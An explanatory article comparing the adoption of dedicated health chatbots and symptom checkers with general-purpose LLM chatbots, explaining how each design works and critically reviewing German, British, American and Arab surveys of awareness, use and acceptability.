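# Why dedicated health chatbots were adopted less than general-purpose AI chatbots, and what acceptability studies found

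## What health chatbots are and how the two kinds differ

A health chatbot is a computer program that people consult about their health by exchanging messages with it. Companies and health services build dedicated health chatbots solely to assess symptoms, coach patients or advise on a disease. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions on any subject, including health. They run on large language models (LLMs), which have learned from large amounts of text to write replies to free-form input.

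Dedicated health chatbots came out years before general-purpose ones, and doctors helped write them, but few people in the surveyed populations used them. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, about a third of US adults had used general-purpose chatbots, which also handle tasks such as homework and travel planning, for health questions. This is surprising, since a person with a worrying symptom might be expected to choose a tool made for symptoms. People may have distrusted the dedicated tools, never heard of them, or found that they couldn't answer their questions. Assessing the last explanation requires some knowledge of how the programs work.

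### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the program ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by picking out a keyword in the user's sentence and turning the sentence into a question. Some early users confided in it. ELIZA was not a dedicated health chatbot in the sense used here, because Weizenbaum wanted to study conversation between people and machines rather than to treat anyone.

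Decades later came symptom checkers, tools that ask about symptoms and return possible causes, advice on urgency, or both. Zawati and Lang (2024), in *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?*, single out an app that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) published in 2013 as perhaps the most sophisticated early example. It put a set of questions to the user and ended in advice that ranged from self-care at home to a visit to the emergency room. The Berlin company Ada Health brought its symptom checker, Ada, to Apple's App Store in 2016. Zawati and Lang date the rival app from the London company Babylon to 2017, but Middleton, Butt and colleagues (2016), in *Sorting out symptoms*, were already describing Babylon's triage tool as a commercial product a year earlier. (Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where to get it.)

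Some chatbots were built specifically for mental health, such as Woebot, which led college students through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Most followed scripts. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 92.5% of mental health chatbots relied on decision trees alone for their dialogue. Users in several studies complained that such programs were repetitive and could not handle open-ended input. *Assistive Chatbots for healthcare* (Sen Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar, 2023), a review of the decade to 2023, also found dissatisfaction with chatbots' language skills.

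After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, both the public and researchers turned their attention to general-purpose chatbots. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, collected 286 studies of LLM chatbots in health, all from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 267 examined general-purpose models and only 15 examined an application built or adapted for a health task, so there is little evidence about dedicated health chatbots that run on LLMs.

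### How a scripted decision tree works

The simplest design is a branching questionnaire. Its authors write every question, every permitted answer and every piece of advice beforehand, and each answer determines what comes next. A tree with separate advice at the end of every possible path would grow exponentially with the number of questions, so working systems take shortcuts. Middleton and colleagues set out the ones in Babylon's 2016 tool, babylon check:

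- The user selects a part of the body and then answers multiple-choice questions, which always include an option such as "none of these".
- Some answers lead directly to an outcome. A seizure, for instance, is a "red flag", a sign that calls for emergency care whatever else the user reports.
- A trigger fires only when several conditions hold together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, or a given answer from a user below a certain age.
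- Other answers add points to a running score of "clinical worry" or subtract them. The total at the end separates people who should see a general practitioner (GP) from those who can go to a pharmacy or stay at home.
- The program discards any outcome that a red flag rules out, and shows the most urgent one left.

The designers aimed for 10 to 12 questions in one or two minutes. They also wanted to trace any advice to the rule that produced it and the authority behind that rule, which a script allows.

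NHS 111 online, a public triage service in England, works similarly. It uses the same algorithm as the 111 telephone line. NHS Pathways' *How it works* explains that questions about life-threatening problems come early, so a long session usually means a milder complaint. According to the NHS, the online service covers about 120 topics, handles one symptom at a time, gives no diagnosis, and cannot advise on a condition that the user already knows about.

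### How a symptom checker updates probabilities

Ada adapts its questions to the user's answers rather than following a fixed path. According to Miller, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, the user first enters basic facts such as age, sex, smoking and diabetes, and then the most troubling symptom. Ada keeps a probability for every condition in its database, recalculates them all after each answer, and picks the next question based on the information it is likely to yield. It uses a Bayesian network, which maps how conditions and risk factors make different symptoms more or less likely.

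A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the program considers only two explanations for a headache, migraine and tension-type headache. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *A decision support system for primary headache developed through machine learning*, give their prevalence in China as 9.3% and 10.3%. If one of the two must be the cause, the starting probability of migraine is 9.3 / (9.3 + 10.3), or about 47%. The program now asks about nausea or vomiting. Among 173 headache patients at a Shanghai hospital, Liu and colleagues recorded this symptom in 52.4% of those with migraine and 18.0% of those with tension-type headache. If the user answers yes, Bayes' rule gives:

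P(migraine, given nausea) = (0.474 × 0.524) / (0.474 × 0.524 + 0.526 × 0.180) ≈ 0.72

A yes to the question about nausea has raised the probability of migraine from 47% to 72%; a no would have lowered it to about 34%. The next question is about sensitivity to light or sound, which 32.1% of the migraine patients and 4.5% of the others reported. A second yes raises the probability to about 95% if the two symptoms occur independently of each other within each disorder. A yes about light or sound raises the probability more than a yes about nausea, but fewer people give it (18% against 34% at the start), so the two are about equally useful as opening questions.

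Advice on what to do must account for the severity of each possible illness as well as its probability, because an unlikely illness can be fatal. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how Babylon's later system did this. For each of six recommendations, from "call an ambulance" to "self-care", the system combined the probability of each disease with the harm the disease would do if the user followed that recommendation. It then chose the recommendation with the least expected harm, with a penalty for recommending more urgent care than the user needed. Fixed red-flag rules overrode the calculation.

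*Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* reports that Ada ends by showing the user one to five possible conditions and a level of urgency. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* compared eight tools on heart attack cases and found that one asked roughly 43 questions per case before giving its results. All eight carried disclaimers that they were not designed to provide diagnosis, advice or treatment.

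### How a large language model works

An LLM generates its replies without a built-in list of diseases or prepared questions. Its developer trains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across a large body of writing, then trains it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. When a user sends a message, the model assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next, given the conversation so far. The software selects one, appends it and repeats this until the reply is complete.

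These probabilities are for words, so the model may write that migraine is likely without having calculated a 72% chance of migraine or any similar figure. Its medical knowledge is stored in the same numerical parameters as its grammar and its recipes, which is why a single program can discuss a rash, explain a hospital letter and plan meals for someone with diabetes. The drawback is that nobody can trace a particular sentence to a rule or to a doctor who approved it, although developers can test the model, give it standing instructions and let it search the web.

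### One question in all three designs

A woman who has had a headache for three days and takes apixaban, a prescription blood thinner, might want to know whether ibuprofen is safe for her. She would also need to know whether the headache is dangerous.

The NHS's *Headaches* page suggests paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) or ibuprofen, and most people can take either. She takes apixaban, however. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* allows paracetamol with apixaban but warns against ibuprofen and aspirin unless a doctor has agreed, because they make bleeding more likely. Paracetamol needs more care with warfarin, an older blood thinner. The NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* advises the lowest dose of paracetamol that controls the pain, since taking more than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days may slow clotting.

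The NHS's *Apixaban* page warns of bleeding in the brain, which may cause a sudden bad headache with confusion, slurred speech or vomiting. It advises people taking the drug to call 111 if they have symptoms of bleeding or have had a head injury. Anyone whose headache began suddenly and is extremely painful should call 999 or go to an emergency department.

| Design | What it takes in | What it returns | Where it stops |
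|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tree (NHS 111 online) | "Headache" as the one main symptom, then fixed answers; the apixaban counts only if a question covers it | Where to get help and how soon, from self-care to an emergency department | At that advice; it might send her to a pharmacist, who could answer the ibuprofen question |
| Probabilistic symptom checker (Ada) | Age, sex, a few existing conditions, the main complaint, and answers to questions that the program selects | One to five possible conditions and a level of urgency | At that list; a question about ibuprofen is not a symptom, so it changes no probability |
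| LLM (a general-purpose chatbot) | The whole question in her own words, with the name of the drug | A written reply that can cover both the headache and the painkiller | Nowhere in particular; she can go on to ask about dose, or about something else |

Her case also shows a weakness in the headache calculation. Nausea and sensitivity to light together raised the probability of migraine to 95%, but the NHS lists both among the possible signs of a brain bleed in someone taking apixaban. The calculation missed this because it included only two conditions. A real symptom checker avoids the mistake only if its makers have included bleeding as a condition and blood thinners as a risk factor. Such gaps are common; Babylon's 2018 model, for example, left out skin conditions, pregnancy and children's illnesses, as Razzaki and colleagues note.

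The LLM has a different weakness, which is that it may miss a drug she doesn't mention. It can connect apixaban with ibuprofen because her message names both. If she had mentioned only a three-day headache and asked about ibuprofen, the standard advice would have answered her question but been unsafe for her. A good chatbot may ask what else she takes, but it doesn't have to, whereas a scripted one asks its red-flag questions of everyone who takes that path. The scripted service is therefore likely to leave her question about the painkiller unanswered, while the LLM may give her a fluent but wrong answer. She would notice only the first failure at the time, which is one reason to judge a tool's safety separately from its popularity.

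### "Dedicated" describes a purpose

The label "dedicated" refers to what a service is for, so a dedicated chatbot can run on a script or an LLM. Equating dedicated chatbots with scripts and general-purpose ones with LLMs is roughly right for the 2010s. Babylon moved from a scored script in 2016 to a probabilistic model in 2018 and remained a dedicated service throughout. The 15 custom applications in the review by Wang and colleagues are LLM programs, and they also count as dedicated because they have a health purpose.

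This complicates any comparison of the two kinds. Someone may prefer ChatGPT to a symptom checker from 2017 because it covers every subject, is already on their phone, or accepts ordinary sentences. A dedicated service could also accept ordinary sentences if it switched to an LLM, but it would no longer be dedicated if it covered every subject.

### Acceptability, intention and adoption

Studies of health chatbots measure acceptability, intention and adoption, which are easily confused. Acceptability is how willing people say they are to use a service, often before they have tried it. Intention is a stated plan to use it, which researchers usually measure by asking whether people agree with a statement such as "I intend to use this". Adoption is actual use, measured from people's own reports or the service's records.

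The waiting-room study by Miller and colleagues measured acceptability after one supervised trial, not adoption. Staff from Ada Health, which also employed some of the authors, approached patients at a London clinic and gave those who agreed a phone with Ada already installed. Of the 503 who answered the question, 443 (88%) said they would use Ada again. An earlier survey of London residents, by the patient group Healthwatch Enfield, had found 63% in favour of using a trusted symptom checker. The gap was wider among people over 70, at 34% in the survey and 22 of 31 in the waiting room. Trying Ada may have won people over, but about a third of the patients approached had declined, and they were probably less keen. Participants did not have to find Ada, install it or think of it when ill, and the researchers did not report whether anyone opened it again at home.

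Wang and colleagues rank evidence by its closeness to real use, from researchers' ratings of chatbot output, through self-reports and sessions that researchers direct, to records of unprompted use. The ranking is useful, but it groups attitudes, intentions and reports of past use together. Studying the adoption gap requires separating them, because someone who says "I would use one" has not reported using one. Reports of past use also contain errors, since people forget, and may not realise that the question-and-answer page on a clinic's website was a chatbot.

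## Population surveys of how many people use each kind

Researchers have mostly surveyed dedicated tools and general-purpose chatbots separately, in different countries and years. The surveys of dedicated tools cover symptom checkers, and two of the most useful were done in Germany before ChatGPT's release. The large surveys of general-purpose chatbots were done after the release, mainly in the United States. Some of the gap in reported use therefore reflects how and where researchers ran the surveys.

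### Symptom checkers in Germany

*Characteristics of Users and Nonusers of Symptom Checkers in Germany* (Kopka, Scatturin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,084 adults from a commercial online panel in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. The sample was drawn to match the German population on age, gender, income and federal state. After reading a description of symptom checkers, 177 people (16.3%) said they knew of such tools, of whom 71 (6.5% of the sample) had used one. Of those 71 users, 29 considered them useful.

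An earlier survey found nearly the same level of use. It was part of CHECK.APP, a German research project on the ethical, legal and social effects of symptom checkers. *‘Better see a doctor?’ Status quo of symptom checker apps in Germany* (Wetzel, Koch and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 850 people, excluding doctors, collected between November 2020 and June 2021. The researchers emailed 50,000 citizens and recruited others through university mailing lists, social media and GPs, then weighted the answers to match the population on age, schooling and gender. Sixty-four people (7.5%, reported as 8%) had used a symptom checker at least once. Of the 786 who had not, 46% were interested in trying one and about half were not.

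Both samples probably lean towards people who would know about such tools. In the panel that Kopka and colleagues used, 92% of participants went online several times a day. Wetzel and colleagues used several recruitment channels, partly to find enough users to analyse. If these recruitment methods affected the usage figures, they more likely raised them than lowered them.

### The awareness funnel

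Both German surveys also separate people who had never heard of symptom checkers from people who had heard of them but not used one.

| Stage | Kopka and colleagues, 2022 | Wetzel and colleagues, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 1,084 | 850 |
| Had heard of symptom checkers | 177 (16% of everyone) | 277 (33% of everyone) |
| Had used one | 71 (40% of those who had heard of them) | 64 (23% of those who had heard of them) |
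| Users as a share of everyone | 6.5% | 7.5% |

Most people in the 2022 survey had not heard of symptom checkers. Of the 1,013 people who had never used one, 907 (90%) did not know about them, and the other 106 knew about them but had not tried one. Even if all 106 had done so, use would have risen only from 6.5% to 16.3%.

Telling the other 907 people about symptom checkers would have produced the same number of new users if only 12% of them had tried one. Lack of awareness therefore looks like the main barrier to use in 2022, even if most people who learn about the tools ignore them.

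People who knew about symptom checkers differed from those who didn't, so 40% of the unaware would not necessarily have become users if they had known. Those who knew were younger (39 against 48 on average), had higher incomes, and more often had a degree (41% against 26%). Three-quarters of them used some kind of health app, compared with 44% of those who had never heard of symptom checkers.

Two effects also push the 40% up. Some people presumably learned that symptom checkers existed because they had a symptom and searched online for help, so their interest came before their awareness. And everyone who has used a symptom checker counts as aware of it, but someone who saw an advertisement and forgot it does not.

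One finding by Kopka and colleagues supports a projection. Among the 177 people who knew about the tools, users and non-users no longer differed in age, gender or education. They conclude that these characteristics explain who hears about symptom checkers, and that people who have heard of them are equally likely to use them whatever their background. But 177 people is a small sample for detecting differences, and the 40% figure could plausibly be anywhere between 33% and 47%. Age and education also don't show whether someone wants such a tool in the first place.

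The CHECK.APP figures are a further reason for caution. Twice as large a share of that sample had heard of symptom checkers, but only 23% of those people had used one, so total use was about the same. A survey that counts more people who only vaguely remember the term will show higher awareness and a lower rate of use among those who are aware. The share of the whole sample that had used one is less affected by this problem. In CHECK.APP, 37% of the people who had never heard of the tools would have had to try one to add as many users as persuading everyone who had heard of them but not used one. Lack of awareness was still a large barrier in that sample, but it was less clearly the main one.

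Half of the non-users in CHECK.APP were not interested in symptom checkers, which also limited use. If everyone who expressed interest had tried one, use would have reached about 50%. The real figure would probably be lower, since some interested people would never try one.

### A much higher figure from Britain

A British survey of 634 adults in February and March 2024 had very different results. *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom* (El-Osta, Riboli-Sasco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 543 (85.7%) had used an online symptom checker and 498 (78.6%) had used NHS 111. Only 45 (7%) had used another symptom checker but not NHS 111.

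The researchers used a convenience sample, made up of people they could easily reach. Most came from Prolific, a website that pays people small amounts to take part in research. The researchers also sent the link to their personal and professional contacts and asked them to pass it on. Participants could read what the study was about before they agreed to answer. The resulting sample was young and educated. Half were 35 or under, 72% had a degree, and only 3% were over 65.

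The shortage of older people in the sample matters most because, after adjustment for other characteristics, people over 65 had about a fifth of the odds of having used a symptom checker that people aged 18 to 25 had. Education made no detectable difference within the sample.

How much of the result recruitment could explain depends on the true share of British adults who had used a symptom checker. The sample contained 543 users and 91 non-users. If the true share were only 10%, users would have to be about 54 times as likely as non-users to take part, which is hard to believe. If it were 50%, they would have to be about six times as likely. That is conceivable when people who spend a lot of time online decide whether to answer questions about an online tool.

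The 85.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate for Britain as a whole, but use there was probably well above the German level. Some participants may have ticked the box for NHS 111 even though they had only phoned the 111 line.

The British result also fits the awareness explanation. Only 36 of the 634 participants (6%) gave never having heard of symptom checkers as a reason for not using one, whereas 84% of people in the 2022 German survey had not heard of them. The way participants were recruited surely lowered the British figure too. Still, NHS 111 is a dedicated tool, and its popularity in this sample makes it hard to argue that people avoid scripted triage whenever they are offered it.

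### General-purpose chatbots in the United States

KFF, an American nonprofit that researches health policy, found that 29% of US adults were using AI tools or chatbots for health information and advice at least once a month in May 2026 (KFF, 2026). In KFF's June 2024 poll, the share was 17% overall and 25% among adults under 30. The two polls give the best measure of growth because they used the same wording and national samples.

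Very little of the growth in using AI for health came from daily users (KFF, 2026). Daily use went from 6% to 7%, which is within the margin of error. The share using AI for health at least weekly, but not daily, rose from 7% to 13%, and the share using it "occasionally" rose from 19% to 31%. The share who never used it for health fell from 63% to 41%.

Growth looks faster in Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care*. Rock Health, an investor in digital health companies, surveyed 8,000 adults in December 2025 and matched them to the US census on age, gender, region, ethnicity and income. It found that 32% had ever used an AI chatbot for health information, up from 16% a year earlier. Anyone who had asked about a diagnosis, treatment options, prescription drugs or another health and wellness subject counted as a user. Use of other digital sources of health information, such as search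 engines and health websites, grew by three percentage points over the same year.

News reports have applied the Rock Health percentages to different groups of people, which changes the apparent size of the gap. The 32% is a share of all 8,000 respondents, as is the 23% who had used ChatGPT for health information. Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* describes the 23% correctly and adds that 15% of respondents had used Gemini. Health Populi's *Consumer adoption of AI for health and self care* (2026) gives the 23% as a share of "seekers" and the 15% as a share of people who use AI for health. That would mean only about 7% of adults had used ChatGPT for health questions, which contradicts Rock Health's statement that ChatGPT users made up nearly three-quarters of the people who used chatbots for health.

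Rock Health found that 5% used chatbots offered by healthcare providers and 4% used those offered by insurers. It gives these figures directly after the 23% of all respondents who used ChatGPT, so they most naturally read as shares of all respondents too. On that reading, about five times as many people used ChatGPT as used provider chatbots. The wording leaves some doubt, and if the 5% referred only to people who had used AI chatbots for health, provider chatbots would have reached fewer than 2% of adults. Pennic (2026), in *Rock Health Survey*, places the 5% and 4% beside the 74% of AI users who turned to general-purpose tools, which makes the ratio of general-purpose to provider chatbot users look like 15 to 1.

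Rock Health also reports that 64% of the chatbot users "engage" with AI for health questions at least weekly, which is about 20% of all adults.

### Why surveys from the same months disagree

Two more national surveys took place in the last months of 2025. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked 5,111 adults in October how often they got health information from each of seven sources. For AI chatbots, 59% answered "never", 18% "rarely", 15% "sometimes" and 7% "often" or "extremely often". The headline figure in Pew's report, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, is the 22% who got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, which leaves out those who answered "rarely".

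Gallup and West Health, a family of American nonprofits concerned with healthcare costs, surveyed 5,660 adults. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that one in four had used AI for health information or advice. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) specifies that they had done so in the past 30 days.

| Survey | Dates | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
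|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 20–26 October 2025 | Getting health information from AI chatbots at least "sometimes" | 22% |
| Pew Research Center | 20–26 October 2025 | The same, at least "rarely" | 40% |
| West Health and Gallup | 27 October–22 December 2025 | Use of an AI tool or chatbot for health in the past 30 days | 25% |
| Rock Health | 1–23 December 2025 | Ever having used an AI chatbot for health information | 32% |
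| KFF | 7–31 May 2026 | Use of AI tools or chatbots for health at least monthly | 29% |
| KFF | 7–31 May 2026 | The same, at least "occasionally" | 59% |

Within about nine weeks at the end of 2025, pollsters' estimates of the share of American users ranged from 22% to 40%. Actual use can't have changed that much in that time.

The estimates differ partly because the surveys cover different time periods. Rock Health would count someone who asked ChatGPT about a rash in the spring and never again as a user, but Gallup would not. Swenson and Sanders report the Gallup, KFF and Pew results as similar: about a quarter of adults in the past 30 days (Gallup), three in ten in the past year (KFF), and two in ten "at least sometimes" (Pew). Part of that agreement is coincidence, since a one-month count should be clearly smaller than a twelve-month count.

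The answer options matter at least as much. In a poll that began in late February 2026, KFF (2026) found that 32% of adults had turned to AI for health advice in the past year. In May, 29% said they did so at least monthly and another 31% said "occasionally". If people meant both sets of answers literally and little changed in between, hardly any of the occasional users had used AI for health even once in the previous year. People probably also choose "occasionally" when they have done something only once or twice, or think they might have. A yes-or-no question about a fixed period is harder to answer so loosely.

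Estimates of the share who never use AI for health are also imprecise. Pew found 59% in October 2025, and KFF found 41% in May 2026. Growth in use accounts for some of this difference. But if the KFF share fell at a steady pace from 63% in June 2024 to 41% in May 2026, it would have been about 48% in October 2025, still 11 points below Pew's. Pew asked about "AI chatbots", whereas KFF asked about "AI tools or chatbots", which may remind people of the AI summaries above their search results. Pew's own estimates are also sensitive to the question asked. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) put the share of users at 34% in June 2026, apparently fewer than the 40% who had answered at least "rarely" the previous October.

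The surveys also reached people differently. Rock Health's respondents answered online and in English. KFF interviewed some people by phone and some in Spanish, and Gallup mailed paper questionnaires to people without regular internet access. Leaving out people who are offline could raise or lower the total by only about a percentage point, because 97% of the adults in the May 2026 KFF poll used the internet at least occasionally. The choice between "rarely" and "sometimes" has a much larger effect.

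Estimates of regular use agree more closely when the question specifies a frequency. Rock Health's figures imply that about 20% of adults were using AI chatbots for health weekly in December 2025, and KFF found 20% the following May. Pew, which used a vaguer scale, found that only 7% did so "often" or more. The American evidence suggests that about a fifth of adults use AI for health every week and that between a third and a half have tried it.

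### A survey across the Arab countries

Outside the United States, the numbers depend even more on who answered. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* (Abdelwahed, Abd El-Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports 12,886 responses from people in 21 Arab countries, collected in May 2024. Its abstract states that 72.5% were aware of AI chatbots and that 26.4% used them for healthcare, but the second figure is a share of only the 9,337 people who had heard of chatbots. The 2,461 people who used them for healthcare were 19% of the whole sample.

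Collaborators in each country recruited the participants through social media. Their median age was 24, and 40% worked or studied in healthcare. Their young age alone would raise the result, because in the Rock Health survey 45% of the youngest adults had used a chatbot for health information, compared with 12% of baby boomers. The international survey also defined chatbots broadly, letting participants name Siri and Google Assistant as well as ChatGPT.

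The study can still be compared with the German data because both measured awareness and then use among people who were aware. In the study, 72.5% of people had heard of general-purpose chatbots and 26.4% of those had used them for health, or 19% of the total. In Germany in 2022, 16.3% had heard of dedicated health chatbots and 40.1% of those had used them, or 6.5% of the total. General-purpose chatbots therefore had about three times the share of users, although a smaller share of the people who knew about them used them for health.

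The samples are too different for the exact ratio to mean much. The two rates of use among people who had heard of each tool also describe different groups, because people hear about ChatGPT for many reasons, while anyone who knows what a symptom checker is knows it is for health.

Awareness was also high beyond young people on Arab social media. In August 2024, only 28% of US adults had heard nothing at all about AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026). But people's knowledge of them could be shallow. When Abdelwahed and colleagues asked the 9,337 people who had heard of AI chatbots what they were, 43% chose the answer that human intelligence powers them.

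### Comparing the two kinds directly

Rock Health's survey, which has published figures for both kinds of chatbot, comes closest to a direct comparison. In the same sample and month, 23% of adults had used ChatGPT for health information, 5% had used a provider's chatbot and 4% an insurer's. The last two figures don't cover all dedicated chatbots, because they exclude independent apps such as Ada. They also reflect lack of access as well as reluctance, since anyone with an internet connection can open ChatGPT, but patients can use a clinic's chatbot only if their clinic has one.

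Gallup's questionnaire is better designed for this purpose. West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information* gives recent users of AI for health a list that includes general chatbots, mental health chatbots and "symptom checker with AI insights", with Ada and Buoy as examples. Gallup reports that general tools such as ChatGPT were the most common choice, at 61% of these users, followed by AI summaries in web searches, at 55%.

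The 61% equals about 15% of all adults in the past 30 days, so a good part of Gallup's "one in four" had not used a general-purpose chatbot. One flaw in the design is that only people who say they have used AI for health see the list. Someone who answered a symptom checker's scripted questions may not think of it as AI, and so would not get the chance to report it.

The German surveys counted anyone who had ever used a symptom checker, so their results aren't comparable with the monthly figures from KFF and Gallup. The American figures for any past use at the end of 2025 were 32% and 40%, roughly four to six times the German shares of 6.5% and 7.5%. This comparison still mixes two countries and a gap of more than three years. Time on the market can't explain the difference, since Ada had been in the App Store for about six years by July 2022, while ChatGPT had existed for only three by December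 2025.

New products will make later comparisons harder. The Rock Health survey took place before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health and Microsoft introduced Copilot Health, according to Fierce Healthcare. Someone who now tells a pollster that they asked ChatGPT about a symptom may have used either the general-purpose chatbot or ChatGPT Health.

Pew's October 2025 survey found that 81% of adults got health information at least rarely from major health websites such as WebMD and Mayo Clinic, about twice the share for AI chatbots. Most Americans are willing to consult an online source that covers only health, so a narrow focus alone cannot explain why so few have used dedicated chatbots. Some may have used WebMD's symptom checker and remembered it only as a visit to the website.

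## Surveys and interviews on willingness to use health chatbots

Researchers have asked people how willing they would be to use a health chatbot, because usage figures don't distinguish those who would turn one down from those who had never come across one. The answers vary widely, with 67%, 40% and 30% of respondents willing in three studies that British teams published between 2019 and 2024.

### The 2019 study and "AI hesitancy"

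The 67% comes from *Acceptability of artificial intelligence (AI)-led chatbot services in healthcare* (Nadarzynski, Miles and colleagues, 2019). The researchers interviewed 29 people about health chatbots and used their answers to write an online questionnaire. They advertised it on social media, and 216 people completed it.

Researchers sorted the interviews into three themes, "understanding of chatbots", "AI hesitancy" and "motivations for health chatbots". *‘AI hesitancy’ is hindering the potential of medical chatbots, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that most participants knew little about what chatbots could do. They were hesitant because they doubted chatbots' accuracy, data security and ability to empathise, but the convenience attracted them. *Perceptions and Needs of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care to Increase Adoption* (Chew and Achananuparp, 2022), a review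 of 26 studies, reports that participants thought a free chatbot could save time by directing people to the right service. Several also liked the anonymity, although others doubted that a chatbot would keep sensitive information confidential.

*How 'AI Hesitancy' is Hindering Healthcare* describes AI hesitancy as the public's reluctance to use AI-led health services, especially for more serious illnesses. The term covers people who are reluctant for different reasons. A demonstration might change the mind of someone who doesn't know what a chatbot is, but someone who has seen one make a mistake probably needs evidence that it has improved.

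The questionnaire measured acceptability by how likely respondents thought they were to use a health chatbot within the next 12 months, and 67% thought they were likely to. Only 6% had heard of health chatbots before, and 3% had used one, so nearly everyone was judging a service they knew only from the questionnaire. Still, 73% preferred to discuss their health with doctors, and about half were unsure whether they could trust a chatbot's advice.

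Two-thirds of the respondents expected to use a health chatbot, but about six of 216 had done so. Reluctance was therefore not the main reason for low use in this sample.

### Reading the odds ratios

The researchers also tested which characteristics were associated with willingness, and reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

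| Characteristic | Odds ratio for being willing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer IT skills, by the respondent's own rating | 0.32 | 0.13–0.78 |
| Dislike of talking to computers | 0.77 | 0.60–0.99 |
| Seeing health chatbots as useful | 5.10 | 3.08–8.43 |
| Positive attitude to them | 2.71 | 1.77–4.16 |
| Seeing them as trustworthy | 1.92 | 1.13–3.25 |

Converting an odds ratio into percentages requires a baseline. For IT skills, the natural reference category is people who rated their skills as good. If 70% of them were willing, slightly more than the 67% in the whole sample, their odds were 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 0.32 gives odds of 0.75 for people with poorer skills, which corresponds to 43%, with a confidence interval of 23% to 65%. These figures would produce the overall 67% if about one respondent in nine had poorer IT skills, which is plausible for an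 online survey. Multiplying 70% directly by 0.32, a common mistake, would give 22%.

Miles, Pinckard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 472 UK adults for *Exploring acceptability of AI-enabled voice assistants and digital AI humans in healthcare*, partly about using assistants such as Alexa for health. Of the daily voice assistant users, 82% were willing, compared with 41% of those who rarely or never used theirs. They write that frequent use "positively influenced willingness" and give an odds ratio of 0.15. The ratio is below 1 because daily users are the reference category, so it shows lower willingness among people who rarely or never used their voice assistant.

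The odds ratio of 0.77 for disliking computers can't be compared directly with the 0.32 for IT skills, because it is almost certainly the change in odds for each step on a rating scale. Its interval, 0.60 to 0.99, is much narrower than a comparison between two groups would give with 216 respondents, where the upper end would be at least about three times the lower end. On a five-point scale, the odds for someone at the top would be about 0.35 times the odds for someone at the bottom (0.77 to the fourth power). Disliking computers could therefore matter about as much as having poor IT skills.

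Perceived usefulness has the largest odds ratio, which is unsurprising because saying that a chatbot would be useful to you is close to saying that you would use it. The researchers also tested each characteristic separately, so the effects overlap, and making a chatbot seem more useful would not necessarily multiply anyone's odds of being willing to use it by five.

### From 67% to 30%

For *Acceptability of artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled chatbots, video consultations and live webchats* (2020), Nadarzynski, Bayley and colleagues gave paper questionnaires to patients at three sexual health clinics in Hampshire, England, between May 2017 and March 2018. Patients answered yes or no to whether they would be willing to use each of three services. Of the 257 respondents, 73% were willing to use a live webchat with a health adviser and 58% a video consultation, but only 40% a chatbot.

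Wu, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *AI Hesitancy and Acceptability*, surveyed people with long-term illnesses between January and March 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They recruited through the Facebook page of diabetes.co.uk, an online patient community, and analysed 888 responses. Only 30.1% of those who answered the question said they were somewhat or very likely to use a health chatbot in the next 12 months if one were available. When asked whether chatbots could give accurate medical advice, 58.5% were unsure, 30.1% said no and 11.4% said yes. Many had little knowledge on which to judge, since 40.5% were not at all familiar with AI chatbots and another 26% were only slightly familiar.

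| Study | Who answered | What they were asked | Share willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadarzynski, Miles and colleagues (2019) | 216 people recruited through social media | Likely to use a health chatbot within 12 months | 67% |
| Nadarzynski and colleagues (2020) | 257 sexual health patients | Willing to use a chatbot to find sexual health information | 40% |
| Wu and colleagues | People with long-term illnesses | Likely to use a health chatbot within 12 months, if available | 30% |
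| Wu and colleagues | The same group | Would like to try the voice chatbot that the team was developing | 65% |
| Miles and colleagues (2025) | 472 UK adults, median age 28 | Will probably or definitely use a voice assistant for health | 59% |

Wu and colleagues got very different results from the same group of people depending on the question. When asked about using a health chatbot within a year, 30% said they were likely to, while 65% said they would try the team's own chatbot. Trying something once is a smaller commitment than expecting to use it, and the question about trying offered no "unsure" option. Fewer people answered that question, which may have raised the figure. But even if everyone who skipped either question is counted as unwilling, the figures are 23% and 41% of the 888 people.

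Wording is a weaker explanation for the gap between 67% and 30%, because both questions asked about the next 12 months, and Wu and colleagues adapted most of their questions from earlier research, including the 2019 study. The gap could still be affected by which answers were counted as a yes. Wu and colleagues counted only the top two answers on a five-point scale, so a study that also counted the middle answer would report a higher figure from the same opinions.

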